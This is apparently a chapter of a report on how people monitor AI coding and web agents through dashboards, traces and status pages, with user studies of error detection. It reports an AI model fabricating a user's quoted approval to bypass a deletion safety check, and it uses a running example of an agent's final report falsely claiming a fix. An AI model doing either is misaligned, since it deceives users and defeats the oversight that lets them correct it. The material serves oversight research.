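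Their own suggestion is to treat claims about actions and claims about outcomes differently. "I edited the date function" needs a link to the edit. "The bug is fixed" needs a link to whatever verified the fix, and if there is no such entry in the log, the interface should mark the claim. For the database job, the result might look like this:

| Claim in the report | Evidence in the log | What the user sees |
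|---|---|---|
| "I updated 30 files" | 30 files edited | A link to the edits |
| "migrated the development database" | Four migrations, the last with exit code 0 | A link to the last migration |
| "All tests pass" | Fourth test run, exit code 0, no later edits | A link to the test output |
| "The application now uses the new database settings" | No command started the application | "No check found" |

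The last row would give the user a reason to start the application, which would reveal the mistake within a minute or so.

A report should show when an action happened relative to others, as well as that it happened. In the date example, a link from "ran the tests" to the third log entry would be correct but misleading, because the agent made more edits after that run. The harness could compare the position of the last test run with that of the last edit and add "four edits since this run", which ordinary software can do without a model.

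Matching claims to evidence is harder. Rules work when a claim names a file or a command, but they settled only 45% of the claims in the September study. The harness could prompt the agent to cite a log entry for each claim as it writes the report, then check that the entry exists and that the command succeeded. An agent could still cite a real entry that doesn't support the claim, such as citing a search through the test files as evidence that all tests pass, but the user would have a specific line to check.

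The same principle applies when software relies on the model's account of what a person said. Anthropic describes a case from its internal monitoring in which a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion. Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation beginning "Bypass limit for deletes please" and attributed it to the user, who had never written it. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. A harness has the user's real messages, so it can look for the approval there. A status page that the agent writes about its own progress needs the same kind of check.

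Links let the user check only what the report claims. If the agent had left out its first sentence, every remaining claim about the database job would have had valid evidence, and the report would have looked more trustworthy than it does now. The harness would then have to add something from the log that the agent hadn't mentioned to expose the mistake, such as a list of configuration files that a search had found but the agent never opened. Here the list would contain only `app/settings.toml`. In a larger project it might contain dozens of files, and the user would again have to know which one mattered.

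## Dashboards and interfaces that people and agents share

Developers often start another agent while they wait for the first. In June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once, and eight of them usually ran three sessions. A developer working this way could easily be answering another agent's question when the name of the leftover configuration file appears in the database job.

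A dashboard condenses the state of one or more agents into something readable at a glance. Dashboards differ in who writes them and in what the user can do from them:

| Kind | Who writes it | What the user can do from it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness status | Ordinary software, from the events in each session | Usually open, answer or stop a session |
| Second-model summary | A model that reads the log but does none of the work | Usually open the session behind the summary |
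| Agent-written page | The agent that is doing the work | Usually only read it |
| Shared control | The harness, the agent and the user, who can all change it | Edit the plan, take over, or continue from an earlier step |

One screen can mix these, and then users may not know which words come from a record and which come from a model.

### Status from the harness

Claude Code's agent view lists a user's background sessions on one screen. Sessions that are ready for review or need input come first, followed by those still working and those that have ended. Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* presents the view as a replacement for rows of terminal tabs and an "overloaded mental ledger" of what to do next.

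The harness sets each row's group and icon, but a model writes the sentence beside them. According to Anthropic's documentation, the row for a working agent shows what the agent has recently written about its own work, updated at most once every 15 seconds. A small Claude model writes a new summary when the turn ends, and every few minutes during a long turn.

Twelve minutes into the database job, the row might read "Running tests after updating the database settings". This text would repeat the agent's mistake, although the icon would correctly show that the session was working. At the end, the small model would summarise a final message whose first sentence is false, and the row would move to the group for completed sessions. That group also includes failed and stopped sessions, so the user has to check the icon to tell them apart.

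Pressing Space in the list opens a panel with the session's question or latest status, where the user can type a reply. If the agent is working, the reply joins its message queue, but a reply consisting only of `/stop` stops the session immediately. The user can't answer a permission prompt from the panel and has to open the full session instead.

Opening agent view can interrupt a running command. In an ordinary session, the left arrow key moves the conversation to the background and shows the list. If a command is running in the foreground, Claude Code normally waits about ten seconds for it to finish, then stops it and moves the session anyway. The agent has no record that the command started and may run it again. A user who pressed the key early in the 3-minute migration to check on another agent could leave the database half migrated. Pressing Ctrl+B first avoids this because it moves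 the command to the background, and background commands carry over.

Agent view can also run a plain shell command in its own row, with the last line of output as the status. No model writes any part of that row. If the user ran the 12-minute test suite this way, the row would show the last line the test runner printed. But the agent wouldn't receive the results, and Claude Code discards the output about five minutes after the command exits.

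VS Code's Agents window does a similar job. Microsoft's *Use the Agents window* (2026) describes it as a place to run parallel sessions, review changes and finish pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project). It includes sessions from Claude and GitHub Copilot, and shows changed files in a separate panel, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with the New Agents Window in VS Code 1.120* (2026). In July, GitHub (2026) announced that VS Code users could see each subagent's model, elapsed time and active tool call. GitHub's website lists Copilot sessions with their status, and users can open a session to see its log, length and token usage, according to GitHub's *Track Copilot sessions*.

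For the database job, the panel of changed files would be more useful than any status field, because it would show that the agent changed `config/database.yml` but not `app/settings.toml`.

### Summaries by a second model

ParallelPilot, the research tool that Long and colleagues built, adds a planner and a dashboard to Copilot. The planner looks for tasks that would edit the same file or depend on each other's results, and suggests which ones to run at the same time. The dashboard then works as follows:

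1. Every two seconds, the tool checks Copilot's session database for new messages. If there are any, it updates its log, and GPT-5 mini updates the history and the one-line summary on the session's card.
2. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, searches the raw log for four signs that the user may need to step in: long inactivity, an error, a question, or a message that the task is complete.
3. The dashboard reloads about every 2.5 seconds. If a session is inactive, has hit an error or has a question, its card turns yellow and blinks. If the agent reports that it has finished, the card turns green.

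A green card moves to the "Done" column only after the user confirms the result. This keeps the agent's claim separate from the user's acceptance of it, although the user can confirm without checking. To answer a question or correct an agent, the user opens that agent's terminal.

The second model can write its summary without interrupting the agent, even while the agent waits for a test suite. It can also draw on the log instead of relying on the agent's final message, but it could still miss the one important entry. In the database job, the failed tests would probably turn the card yellow, but the one-line explanation would be about a query that needed rewriting. The green card at the end would include a prompt to check the result, but no suggestion to start the application.

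### Sixteen developers with and without ParallelPilot

In August 2026, Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers from one company. Each developer worked on two small applications, a dating site and a social shopping site, using ParallelPilot for one and only Copilot for the other. The researchers varied which tool and which application came first, so that practice would not favour either condition.

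Each block lasted 20 minutes and had six tickets, which are short descriptions of work to do. Two of the tickets required changes to the same file, and one ticket depended on another. Without ParallelPilot, participants could still open several sessions, ask Copilot for a plan, make separate copies of the project and keep notes.

| Measure | Copilot only | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
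| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions successfully redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The last four rows are participants' own ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. All seven differences were statistically significant except those in control and successful intervention.

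Fourteen participants finished all six tickets with ParallelPilot, compared with eight without it. The true gain in output may be larger, since anyone who finished all six had no more tickets to complete. Six of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first applied its planning ideas when they later worked without it.

Some or most of the gain may have come from the planner rather than from better visibility, though. Participants who reported a bigger improvement in planning and coordination also tended to show a bigger increase in tickets per minute, with a correlation of 0.62. Those who reported a bigger improvement in monitoring tended to feel more efficient, but there was no significant link to completing more tickets. These were exploratory comparisons among 16 people, and the study didn't test the planner and dashboard separately.

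Participants' comments suggest why noticing more didn't make them feel more in control. The dashboard could show that an agent had stalled, but participants had to look more closely at the code to judge whether a busy agent was doing the right thing. One participant described "a tendency to just keep going forward", with fewer follow-up questions and less inspection. Two others said that checking each session by hand made them reconstruct what the agent was doing, which helped them remember it. They did this less with the dashboard, which one described as "giving up my internal representation".

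Participants also didn't find the agents' work much easier to verify. Nine saw no difference, four preferred ParallelPilot for this and three preferred working without it. With 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in control. But the same people reported a very large improvement in noticing when agents needed them, so the difference between the two results is hard to dismiss.

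The study can't show whether participants caught more faults, because they didn't have to review any code and the researchers only lightly checked that each completed ticket matched a real change in the project. A ticket with a mistake like the one in the database job might well have counted as complete. Twenty minutes is also little time to forget what an agent was doing, so a dashboard might help more when someone returns after a long meeting. Of the 16 participants, 15 described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel, and people who already have their own system might gain less.

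### Pages and files that the agent writes

The working agent can also write its own status page. *Artifacts Come to Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code gained a feature for this, called artifacts, on June 18. Anthropic's *Share session output as artifacts* defines an artifact as a live, interactive web page that Claude Code publishes from a session to a private address.

To make a page, Claude writes it as a file in a temporary folder outside the project. After the user approves publishing it, the page opens in their browser. According to Anthropic, it stays private until they share it. To update the page, Claude edits the file and republishes it at the same address, and anyone who has it open sees the new version. Older versions remain available.

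Anthropic's *Claude Code now supports artifacts* gives the example of an engineer who starts investigating a fault before the team's morning meeting. Claude searches the logs and publishes a page with a timeline, the changes that may have caused the fault and a chart of error rates. By the time the meeting starts, Claude has updated the page twice, and the team can look at the findings together without waiting for the engineer to explain them.

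Such a page is only as current as its last update. *Artifacts Come to Claude Code* describes it as updating on its own while the session runs. According to Anthropic's more specific documentation, the user can ask for a revision, or a long-running task can publish again as it makes progress. A trade-press article, *Anthropic Brings Live Shareable Artifacts to Claude Code*, calls the result "a capture of work", which better describes what the reader sees between updates.

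If the agent in the database job runs its tests in the foreground, it can't update the page for 12 minutes. The page would look the same if the agent had crashed in the first minute, or if it had finished the tests but not yet published again.

Many developers use ordinary text files instead. Seven of the 14 people that Long and colleagues interviewed kept files of decisions and results. One used files called `NOTEBOOK.md` and `RESULTS.md`. Another had a file for each task, listing the plan, past attempts, progress and remaining work. A third relied on such files to catch up after a break and said, "I'm not looking at code."

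Developers also give these files to later sessions as context. This saves repeating the background, but it can preserve a mistake. If `NOTEBOOK.md` wrongly recorded that the live settings were in `config/database.yml`, a later agent would have no reason to search for them again.

A different agent can keep the page current. Anthropic's announcement of agent view mentions early users with "dashboard updaters", sessions that repeat on a schedule and show the time of their next run in the list. An updater can work while the main agent waits for its tests, if it can read the main agent's log. This requires extra model calls, and the page becomes a second model's summary, with the same risk of leaving out the important entry.

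### A status page for the database job

A better page would have the agent write as little as possible, because agents' reports on their own work omit most of what the log contains. The harness can fill in any field that describes an action, and the agent can supply its assumptions and intentions, which the log doesn't record.

Here is how the page might look at minute 12, two minutes into the first test run:

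| Field | What the page shows | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Move the application to the new database library | The user's message |
| Current command | Test suite, running for 2m 0s | Harness |
| Latest output | 96 of 600 tests finished, 3 seconds ago | Test runner |
| Finished work | 30 files edited; migration finished with exit code 0 | Tool log |
| Configuration files found but not opened | `app/settings.toml` | Tool log |
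| Assumption | The live settings are in `config/database.yml` | Agent |
| Next step | Fix any queries that fail | Agent |
| Age of the agent's notes | 5 minutes; two commands started since | Harness |
| Page last refreshed | 1 second ago | Harness |

The page is worth having because it shows the two rows about configuration files together. Seen separately, the unopened file means little and the assumption sounds reasonable. A user who knows the project and sees both rows has a good chance of noticing the mistake, and a user who doesn't know it might ask what the other file is for.

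Claude Code already has most of what this page needs. It keeps session logs and supports hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at certain events. A hook could run a short script after every tool call to copy the relevant log entries into a template. The agent would write only its assumption and next step, in a separate file, so it couldn't change the other rows by accident. Hooks run only when an event occurs, so a timer would have to refresh the elapsed time and the latest test output.

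The agent's notes will still go out of date, because it can't revise them during a foreground command. The harness could ask for new notes before any command likely to last more than a minute. It could also show how many commands have started since the agent last wrote notes, as in the table. At minute 22, when the first test run has failed and the agent is fixing queries, "Next step: Fix any queries that fail" would still be roughly right. By the fourth run, the note would be wrong, and the high count would make that obvious.

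The "Page last refreshed" row is meant to reveal when the page itself stops working. If the script in the browser counts the seconds since the last refresh, the number would keep growing after a crash.

Nine rows are about right for one agent. A user with three sessions would have 27 rows, and would probably prefer a list, like agent view, that opens into this page.

### Displays that also steer the agent

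A shared control lets the user redirect the agent through the display. Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype that Microsoft Research released in 2025, does this for tasks in a web browser. The agent drafts a plan, and the user can edit, add or delete steps before the agent starts. The interface then shows the agent's browser as it works. The user can take over the browser at any point, for example to log in to a website, and then hand it back. Researchers have since used Magentic-UI's traces in experiments on how people find errors.

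As with Claude Code's plan mode, the user of the database job could correct the file name before the agent edited anything, if the plan named the file. The user would probably approve a step that was only "Update the connection settings".

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, applied a similar idea to a coding agent. They first interviewed 12 experienced users, who distrusted agents' summaries because these often reported actions without evidence. The users also disliked having to choose, when an agent went wrong, between letting it continue and risking more errors, or restarting it and losing the work that was right.

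The researchers' tool, VibeTrace, runs on top of OpenCode. It builds a trace from a sequence of events, each with five parts:

*e* = (*a*, *s*, *o*, *t*, *r*)

Here *a* is the action, *s* is the state in which it ran, *o* is its output, *t* is the time and *r* is the state afterwards. When the agent in the database job reads the leftover file, *a* is the read, *o* is the file's 38 lines and *t* is 00:11. VibeTrace recognises 12 types of action, including reading, writing, running a command, asking for permission and compacting the context.

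The tool groups these events into cards, one for each subtask or subagent. Each card shows actions as icons, with arrows for their order and dependencies. Larger icons represent actions that took longer, more opaque icons represent actions that used more tokens, and red icons represent actions that failed. New icons appear as the agent works, and clicking one takes the user to the matching part of the full conversation.

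The user can correct the agent by forking the trace at any earlier action. The agent keeps everything up to that point and continues on a new branch with the user's instruction. The old branch stays visible in grey for comparison.

One participant used this while building a web application that suggests meals. They had agreed on the features with the agent, which then built the whole application in a visual style they didn't want. The participant forked the trace just before the agent started building and told it to settle the design first. The agent asked several questions about style and then built a version that suited them better, without discussing the features again.

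Forking worked well there because the mistake came after the useful discussion. In the database job, the mistake comes before most of the useful work, so forking would have the same drawback as rewinding, and steering would be quicker. Forking might still help a user who had stopped trusting the agent's other conclusions.

### VibeTrace compared with an ordinary log

To test the display, Yan and colleagues took ten excerpts from real coding sessions and wrote a multiple-choice question about each. The questions asked what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Twenty people who had used coding agents answered all ten online. Each person saw five excerpts as ordinary OpenCode output and five in VibeTrace's format, and the researchers swapped the formats for half the group.

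Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the ordinary output. They also answered faster, averaging 44.0 seconds per question instead of 99.7. Both differences were statistically significant. Each participant answered five questions in each format, so the accuracy gain is about one more correct answer per person.

This is good evidence that a structured trace helps people find an answer when they already have a question. But participants knew there was something to find, and the question told them what to look for. The researchers also wrote the questions, which may have suited what their display shows best. Nobody steered a running agent, and the experiment didn't measure whether people would have looked at the trace without being asked.

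In another part of the study, eight experienced users worked on two tasks with VibeTrace. Cursor positions suggest that six of them spent most of their time in the trace panel. Because the researchers had asked them to interpret what the agent was doing and look for errors, this probably overstates how much people would watch in ordinary work. Participants usually started from the conversation and opened the part of the trace they needed. Some cared mainly about the final result, while others inspected the trace often.

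The paper also reports a benchmark test in which VibeTrace turned corrections into reusable instructions for later tasks. Averaged over five runs, the success rate on 20 new coding tasks rose from 65% to 68%, a gain of less than one task, and the cost fell by 15.5%. A script supplied the corrections based on whether the code passed the benchmark's tests, so the result is weak evidence of how well people steer agents.

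Red icons are useful when something has visibly failed. In one participant's session, an agent researched two ways of building an interface but never produced the web page the participant had asked for. Three red icons led to the explanation. One marked a harmless limit on web searches, and the other two showed that the agent had no tool for writing files.

In the database job, the agent read the leftover file successfully, so the file's icon would look much like those of the other 29 files, not red. The failed tests would be red, but they would lead the user to the old queries.

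### A graph of what the agent changes

Some displays show which parts of the project the agent's actions affect, whereas a trace follows the actions themselves. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) built a coding interface with a graph of the project next to the chat. Each box on the graph stands for something the software does, such as "Budget tracking", rather than a file, and arrows with labels such as "feeds into" connect the boxes.

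A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, draws the graph from the project's files and records which files belong to each box. While the coding agent reads or edits a file, the matching box blinks. When the turn ends, the boxes that changed stay highlighted until the user's next request. The language model then uses the new code and the old graph to update the graph, trying to leave unaffected parts unchanged. The graph has at most about eight boxes so that people can take it in at a glance. Users can click on a box for more detail or use it to request a change.

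Chou and colleagues randomly assigned eight developers to this interface and eight to the same interface without the graph. The developers had 15 minutes for each of three tasks on an open-source text-formatting program, and each task built on the last. They then took a test on how the program worked, during which they could still read the interface.

| Median result | With the graph | Chat only |
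|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had built, out of 16 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Understanding of how components relate, out of 18 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Knowledge of exact code locations, out of 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Extra time on later tasks compared with the first | 0.4 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Trust in the agent, from 4 to 20 | 17 | 18 |

The two groups understood the features they had built about equally well. The graph users seemed to know more about how the parts fit together and less about where the code was, but with eight people in each group, either difference could be due to chance. The clearest result is that people without the graph slowed down on the later tasks, while people with it hardly did. Chou and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so they treat it as something to test again. A Claude model marked the answers, and no person marked them independently.

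All 16 developers completed every task, often by pasting the description straight into the chat. Such tasks require little understanding of the program, which may have hidden some of the graph's benefit. This also means the study provides no evidence on whether the graph helps people rescue a job that is going wrong.

The developers used the graph mostly for viewing. They made 43 of their 47 requests through the chat, and one person made the other four. One participant explained that when a change affected several boxes, it was hard to know which to start from. To check the agent's work, people wanted tests that the agent couldn't see and line-by-line comparisons of the code.

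The graph highlighted the affected parts after each of 19 requests, but participants inspected one of those parts before their next request only nine times. All eight participants acknowledged accepting at least some changes without really checking them. This may be partly because the tests were passing, as they eventually do in the database job.

The mistake in that job concerns an exact location, so the graph would be a poor way to find it. A box called "Database connection" would probably cover both configuration files, so it would blink as the user expected while the agent edited `config/database.yml`.

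## Whether seeing more helps people catch errors

The developers who tested ParallelPilot got much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but they didn't feel significantly more in control, and nobody counted the errors they caught. Other researchers have measured how often people catch errors, mostly by having them inspect work that contained a known error and recording how often they found it.

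### Three kinds of oversight

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, separate three things that people tend to run together:

- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people believe they have checked the agent's work. The study measured it with two ratings from 1 to 5, one for confidence in the result and one for thoroughness.
- Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to get evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as reading the code, rereading the requirements, running extra tests or questioning the agent.
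- Effective oversight means that the checking finds the fault and the person gets it fixed.

A participant can easily feel confident and thorough but still miss a defect. One task in the study was a function that totals each member's charges. It should add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds too. Suppose a participant rereads the requirements, then tests the function with an approved charge of $30 and a cancelled charge of $10. It correctly returns $30, so the participant rates both confidence and thoroughness at 5. A test with a $30 charge and a $30 refund would have exposed the defect, because the function would have returned $30 instead of zero.

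The user of the database job could make the same mistake by running the test suite a fifth time. It would load the leftover configuration file and pass again.

### Silent and blatant defects

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short Python functions to write with a coding agent. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two had a silent defect that the study's automatic checks missed, and two had a blatant defect that failed the checks and triggered a comment explaining the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality. Smart glasses tracked participants' eyes, and a watch recorded their heart rate and breathing.

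Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable data, or 39%. The paper reports that people readily spotted blatant defects but gives no fix rate for them. Such a rate would be hard to interpret because participants had to pass the checks before handing in their code.

The success rate depended heavily on the defect, while confidence hardly varied:

| Task | The silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence |
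|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
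| Merge tags, ignoring capital letters | Took capitals into account when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Almost everyone checked something. The researchers traced all 71 attempts through the steps that usually lead to a fix:

1. In 65 attempts, the participant did at least one check beyond the compulsory one.
2. In 40, a check addressed a specific risk in the requirements. Most of the others were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.
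3. In 35, the check produced evidence that exposed the defect.
4. In 30, the participant understood what the evidence meant.
5. In 26, the participant fixed the defect. Participants fixed two more by other routes, such as reading the code directly.

That leaves 43 defects that nobody fixed. In 34 of these cases, the participant never produced evidence that would have revealed the problem. In five they had the evidence but misread it, and in four they recognised the defect but didn't fix it. A clearer display of results might have helped in the five cases where the evidence was misread. To help in the 34 cases without evidence, the display would have had to show participants what to test, for example by listing the requirements that no test had covered.

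This may explain why people did so well with VibeTrace. They knew what to look for from the questions Yan and colleagues asked, while most of the unsuccessful participants in the Python study had failed to work that out for themselves.

### Confidence, time and eye movements

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a silent defect. In the first round of three tasks, confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. They then saw how their first three solutions had done, but the averages in the second round were still close, at 4.22 and 3.94.

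The thoroughness rating was more informative, averaging 4.14 after successes and 3.49 after failures. It was most useful when compared with the same person's other ratings, since some people give higher scores than others. Because participants gave the rating after finishing each task, finding a defect may have made them feel they had been thorough.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code. They also spent 62% of the time not typing in successful attempts, compared with 43% in unsuccessful ones. They may have been reading or thinking.

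Eye tracking was no better than confidence at identifying effective oversight. Across all participants, those who fixed a defect made fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one point) per minute. But the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other made slightly more fixations during the task they got right. Heart rate and breathing didn't distinguish successes from failures. If a coding tool used a webcam or mouse movements to confirm that someone was supervising, this would reveal very little about whether they were likely to catch a mistake.

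Participants with more Python skill fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect.

The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but were more likely to recognise a defect in the second. One said that failing a task they thought had gone well made them suspect a trap. Developers don't usually find out so soon which defects they missed, so the first-round figure is probably the better guide to ordinary work.

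A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Only six people had the tasks in that second order, so this is a hint at most. If the effect is real, users would be less likely to catch a silent defect in the database job, where the agent deals with the failed tests and the last thing the user sees is a success.

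### Three studies of Magentic-UI

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a web agent. The studies used Magentic-UI, which shows the agent's plan, its browser and a log of its actions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

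In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could watch the agent, correct it or take over its browser. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the following wrong:

- 1 of 9 attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart
- 5 of 10 attempts to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site
- 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium

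In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which showed three items in the cart, but the browser showed two. Much of Magentic-UI's log is the agent's own description of its actions, so it has the same weakness as a self-report.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three ended up with the right answer.

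Participants sometimes accepted wrong answers even though they had a live view, a log and full control of the browser. Nobody worked without these, so the study can't show how much the display helped.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants saw a task and the agent's answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. They could always read the original log as well.

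| Summary | What it shows | Wrong answers identified | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps, in order | 39% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | A written explanation with links to screenshots | 52% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 9 min 2 s |

These percentages are 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. Each summary came with its own tasks, so some of the difference could come from how hard the tasks were. People also took longest with the specification, and the extra time may have helped them as much as the format did.

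For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that combined the checklist and assumptions with the full log and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
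| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence, when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but they didn't find more of them. The paper's averages imply that participants identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people wrongly rejected with the ordinary interface. When people missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right if they were using the new interface.

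The green check marks beside completed requirements may be partly responsible. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met also got a check mark. A page for the database job that worked the same way would show a check mark next to "The application uses the new settings".

### What Hedges' g and 12 participants can show

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in units of how much individual results vary. For two separate groups of results, it is:

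*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the two averages, *s* is the pooled standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread within the groups), and *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. When people found an error, they took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new interface and 270.8 seconds with the ordinary one. Dividing the difference by the pooled standard deviation, about 61.7 seconds, gives −0.67, which the correction reduces in size to −0.65. The minus sign means people were faster with the new interface. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

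The confidence interval for accuracy, meaning the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study can't rule out that the interface helps a lot. The interval for time spent finding errors includes zero, and the interval for confidence after a missed error only just excludes it. The calculation of this last interval treats each judgement as independent, although some came from the same person, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

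Twelve participants are enough to show that a problem exists. If a quarter of users made a particular kind of mistake, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of the 12 would make it. But a study this small can't measure precisely how common the mistake is or reliably detect a moderate improvement. The rise in misplaced confidence is therefore worth testing again, especially since confidence was also a poor guide in the larger Python study.

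### Too much detail

People may miss errors because the important steps are hard to find among the rest. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and marked every step that someone would need in order to check the answer. An average run had about 12 steps, of which three were needed for this. The others were failed attempts, scrolling, page loads and searches that found nothing useful.

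Their tool picks out the pages the agent relied on and reopens them with the same filters and search terms, so the user can check the answer there. In a test with 14 people, the tool reduced the time and effort needed, but that comparison includes only tasks they completed correctly. Like the third Magentic-UI study, this test is better evidence that a shorter record saves time than that it helps people catch more errors.

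Selecting what to show can also remove the clue that would help someone catch an error. The tool missed 14% of the pages that people had marked as relevant. In the database job, a similar tool for code might keep the search that listed both configuration files. But if it showed only the files the agent had used, it would leave out `app/settings.toml`.

### A reasonable process taken as proof

Participants in the second Magentic-UI study often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach made sense. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". This is a form of overreliance, which means accepting an agent's output when one should have rejected it. An agent can carry out a sensible step badly, and a flowchart shows the steps much more clearly than how well the agent performed them.

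A flowchart of the database job would look excellent. Like a careful programmer, the agent finds the settings, updates the code, migrates the database, runs the tests, fixes the failures and repeats until everything passes.

The evidence on flowcharts is mixed, though. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned finished agent runs into graphs and let users open each step to see its inputs and outputs. Twenty people reviewed runs with and without the graph. They correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

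The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Wu and colleagues compared a graph with a chat window that showed the prompt, a progress checklist and the final result. The Magentic-UI study compared a flowchart with other summaries, all of which included evidence about the agent's work. A graph could be better than little information about the process and still be worse than a list of requirements.

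How much the graph helps also depends on whether the error changes its shape. In one task, the agent had sent two groups of news articles to each other's destinations. The graph made this visible, and correct judgements rose from one in six to five in six. In another, the agent had accepted a fictional place as a location in Europe. Every step was in the right order, and the graph made little difference: correct judgements rose only from two in six to three in six. The wrong configuration file is also an error that doesn't change the graph's shape.

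Every run that participants reviewed in the graph study contained an error, so an interface that only made people more suspicious would have scored well. The study can't show whether the graph would also lead people to reject good work.

How people used the evidence seemed to matter more than how much they had. Those who looked only at the final output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, and those who looked only at the graph were wrong in both of theirs. People who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the original request, were right in 17 of 23. Participants chose their own methods, so the more careful ones may have been more likely to compare sources. But comparing sources is also how a user would notice that a search returned two configuration files and the agent read only one.

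### Divided attention

A detailed display can also draw people's attention away from the work it is meant to help them check. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied websites designed to manipulate users, for example with a pre-ticked box that shares personal data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on eight others. For the supervised tasks, they watched a split-screen recording with the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other.

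Eight participants described switching between the two sides and often missing actions because the page changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, since the display didn't explain it. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked and overlooked manipulative claims about the others. People reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks when they supervised the agent, compared with 59% when they worked alone.

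Yet participants fell for fewer of the tricks with the agent. Avoidance rates were higher for 10 of the 16 types of trick, the same for four and lower for two. The paper's text reports an improvement in 14 tasks, which seems to count the ties. Participants often stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, which meant they could avoid a trick without having seen it.

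Some of the tricks were avoided because of Operator itself. When Tang and colleagues tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 tricks and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Participants supervising Operator avoided those five least often, at rates between 25% and 82%. Each rate comes from only about a dozen people, but the pattern is a reason to doubt that asking for approval is enough when the person can't see what is wrong.

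The study tested only one screen layout, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from the split screen. Watching any fast-moving agent might cause the same difficulty. Developers who supervise three coding sessions would have to divide their attention further, but they can scroll back through a log, and participants were less likely to go back through a video.

### Not knowing what correct means

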